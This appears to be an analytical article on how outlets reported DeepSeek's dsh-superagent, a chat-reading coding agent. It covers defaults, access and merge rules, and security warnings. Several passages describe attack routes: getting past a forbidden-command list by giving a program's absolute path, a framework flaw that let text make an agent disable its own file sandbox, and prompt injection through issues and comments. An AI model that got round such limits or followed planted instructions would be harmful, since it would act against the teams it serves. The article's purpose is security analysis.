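Near the top of its story, Bloomberg reported that the new open-source offering can "proactively monitor group chats" among developers and suggest solutions "without being summoned". On the same day, Constantin reported for The Next Web that the agent acts only when someone asks or when one of the team's own rules allows it. Readers of the two stories might come away with different expectations about whether the agent interrupts conversations or waits to be called.

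The two statements are compatible because a direct request is not the only way to start work. A team can also write a rule that covers messages addressed to nobody. For example, if a developer only grumbles about a bug and the agent fixes it, nobody summoned the agent, but a team rule allowed it to act.

However, Constantin's statement applies in every mode, while Bloomberg's applies to the public code only after a team changes a setting. By default, the prototype only records the unrequested work it would have accepted. Bloomberg attributed its claim to the Harness team's WeChat post, which described a design and the team's internal use of it. But Bloomberg's sentence is about the open-source release, and readers can't tell from the word "can" that the feature starts switched off.

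Constantin's article described both the monitoring, citing Bloomberg's reporter Debby Wu, and the restriction, citing DeepSeek's philosophy document. The Chinese column 字母榜 also explained that the agent needs a team rule before it can act unprompted.

Other outlets differed mostly in their choice of verb. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) reported that the proposed system "would" identify matters needing attention without explicit instructions, which is the right word for a design. In Digital Trends, Pal's *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex’s lunch* (2026) said that the agent "aims to" spot problems and suggest solutions before developers prompt it. In DevOps.com, Smith's *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (2026) said that the prototype "can initiate bug fixes without direct prompting",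 which is ambiguous in the same way as Bloomberg's sentence. Pal's and Smith's headlines both present an agent that doesn't wait, but under the default settings the prototype does wait before doing work that nobody has requested.

The *South China Morning Post* also covered the release. According to Constantin, its reporter Ben Jiang drew on the design article and described the goal of sparing people from coordinating and checking on several agents.

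### Access and merging

Pogorelec gave the most precise account of the access rules in a short article for the security site Help Net Security on 2 November. She covered who can ask for work, how the agent handles requests that are not explicit, and who merges the code. She did not name any vulnerability or say whether she thought the rules were strong enough.

Pogorelec wrote that no message can expand what the agent is allowed to do. Readers could easily take this as a broader assurance than it is, since hostile text can still misuse the permissions a Worker already has. She also did not mention that Workers run commands without asking anyone, which is a notable omission for a security publication because DeepSeek's documents describe this behavior.

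Two shorter items mentioned access only briefly. TechNode wrote of "authorized requests" without explaining who authorizes them. The Russian business daily Kommersant reported in *DeepSeek показала ИИ-помощника для выполнения задач из рабочих чатов* (2026) that the agent takes requests from team members with the right permissions, and otherwise acts only under rules the team has set in advance.

Antipov, writing for the Russian security site SecurityLab, added a detail about merging that Pogorelec left out. He reported that people merge by default, but a team can separately set up automatic merging. The standard instructions then allow it, he wrote, only for pull requests that the agent prepared, that have the necessary approvals, and that change under 200 lines. This fits Pogorelec's account if the conditions apply once a team has named a merging account.

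The line limit would do little to stop the shop's rounding mistake, which might be a single line, but it would hold back a 250-line file of harmless tests. It is also unclear whether "necessary" approvals are the ones GitHub requires for the branch. If they are, an unprotected branch would need none. The conditions are instructions to a model, so GitHub doesn't count the lines or refuse the merge.

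### Explicit warnings

Antipov gave the clearest warning in the early coverage. He reported that the prototype does not fully isolate its Workers, citing DeepSeek's document on how tasks run. The prototype gives each task its own directory and has a list of forbidden commands, but DeepSeek states that neither is a complete security boundary.

A Worker can start a forbidden program by giving its absolute path (its full location on the disk), because the list may block only the program's short name. The list is still useful against accidents, since a model that makes a mistake will usually type the short name. It offers much less protection against someone who is trying to get round it.

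Antipov also warned that a model's error, or a malicious instruction in an issue or comment, could lead to a real action in the development environment, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. He did not report that this had happened. The risk gives administrators a specific reason to run the agent in a container or virtual machine.

Smith warned DevOps teams (who run the systems for building and releasing software) of "new challenges around permissions, pipeline security, observability and code verification". A pipeline is the series of automated steps that tests and releases code, and observability means being able to tell what a running system is doing. dsh-superagent raises questions in all four areas, but Smith's warning does not identify a specific flaw.

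Kommersant and Antipov both repeated DeepSeek's warning that the code may contain errors and that users should check it first. The warning doesn't specify which parts to check, and nearly every research prototype comes with a similar one.

### Praise for an agent that stays silent

字母榜 was the most enthusiastic about the agent's restraint. Its headline says Super-Agent takes the initiative but knows even better when to shut up, and a later heading calls shutting up the agent's strongest ability.

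字母榜 starts from DeepSeek's view that every message takes up somebody's attention, and contrasts Super-Agent with an ordinary agent that sees a bug report. The ordinary agent immediately announces that it is analysing the problem, posts a progress update ten minutes later, and reports after half an hour that it couldn't reproduce the bug. People have read three messages and gained nothing, whereas an agent following DeepSeek's policy of silent repair would have posted none of them. 字母榜 concludes that the information an agent produces is different from the value it provides, and that people shouldn't have to act as secretaries to an AI.

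This is a good argument about notifications, but 字母榜 based its praise on DeepSeek's documents and published example. 雷峰网 later tested the agent hands-on, and the results give some reason to doubt that it "knows" when to be quiet. The agent did not ask the tester to clarify a vague request and did not reply to the late cancellation. A short message would have been worth the interruption in both cases.

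字母榜 also treats limits on an agent's messages and limits on its actions as the same kind of restraint. It praises an agent that doesn't report progress without a result, act without permission or create unnecessary messages. Only the restriction on acting without permission is a form of access control, while the other two concern considerate communication. A Worker could run several hundred commands without posting a message, and the team couldn't tell from its silence what those commands did. 字母榜 recognizes that limits matter more as agents take more initiative, and it advises deciding in advance which results need approval and when the agent must stop and ask. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that restraint makes a company more likely to achieve artificial general intelligence, but this claim about companies offers little evidence about a coding agent.

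The column's only explicit warning is about the cost of the extra tokens the design uses. *Super-agent架构突破 个人智能体加速落地* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, treated the extra token use as good news. On 4 November it cited research notes predicting that such agents would raise demand for computing power and benefit companies that supply it.

### What the stories left out about chats

Several outlets stated plainly that the agent reads conversations. Pogorelec's headline describes an agent that "watches team chats for work", and The Next Web describes one that "reads team chats". But Pogorelec, Antipov, TechNode, Kommersant and 字母榜 did not discuss whether people in a chat would know about the agent, how long their messages would stay on the host or which company's model would receive them.

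字母榜 came closest to describing the risks. It explained that fixed rules determine which groups the agent may look at, but presented them only as a way to save time and money.

Bloomberg used the word "monitor" to describe a feature of a product that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, not to warn about surveillance. *DeepSeek випускає покращений агент кодування з метою конкуренції з Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story. Much of it concerns business, including a funding round in which DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). It does not mention who may assign work, what the agent does by default or the privacy of chat members.

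The table compares the main claims with DeepSeek's documentation, as Pogorelec, Constantin, Antipov and 字母榜 report it. The last column lists conclusions a reader might draw that neither the story nor the documentation supports.

| Claim in the coverage | What the documentation supports | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can monitor chats and suggest solutions unprompted (Bloomberg) | It can do so in auto mode if a team rule covers the message. By default it only records the work. | That it does so as soon as a team installs it |
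| The agent acts only on request or under a team rule (Constantin, Kommersant) | The philosophy document contains this restriction. | That it reads only requests |
| Messages cannot expand its permissions (Pogorelec, Antipov) | The host enforces the team's lists and rules. | That hostile text is harmless |
| Workers are not fully isolated (Antipov) | Separate directories and the list of forbidden commands are not a complete security boundary. | That someone has already exploited this |
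| The agent knows when to stay silent (字母榜) | It should speak only when it has a result, needs a decision or cannot finish. | That a silent agent is idle |

### Reports since the release

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a security vulnerability in dsh-superagent itself, an attack or data leak involving it, or a change to its default settings. There is also no known assessment of the prototype by an independent security researcher. The closest to one is a test by 雷峰网, in which the author found obvious gaps in security and permission control. The known bug with late notifications blocks valid requests but does not give anyone unauthorized access.

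Researchers have paid more attention to DeepSeek Harness, the framework underneath. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes a serious flaw that let an attacker use text to get an agent to remove the limits on which files it could change. DeepSeek fixed the flaw on 27 August, two months before releasing dsh-superagent, so it now matters mainly to teams with an old copy of the framework. The article also quotes the framework's reference for the affected version, in which "reads and network access are not confined" by default. This supports Hanks's description of the default limits.

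The cryptocurrency theft that 0xAA described in November also concerned DeepSeek Harness, and the account does not mention dsh-superagent.

Five weeks without a reported vulnerability is weak evidence that the prototype is safe. The company VulnCheck published its record of the framework's flaw on 8 September, 12 days after the fix, so a flaw reported privately to DeepSeek might not be public yet. A company whose agent leaked a file might also prefer to keep the leak quiet.

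Prompt injection is the most serious known weakness. It might never appear in a list of vulnerabilities, because a Worker that follows malicious instructions in a bug report can do harm with commands and permissions that DeepSeek's documentation describes.
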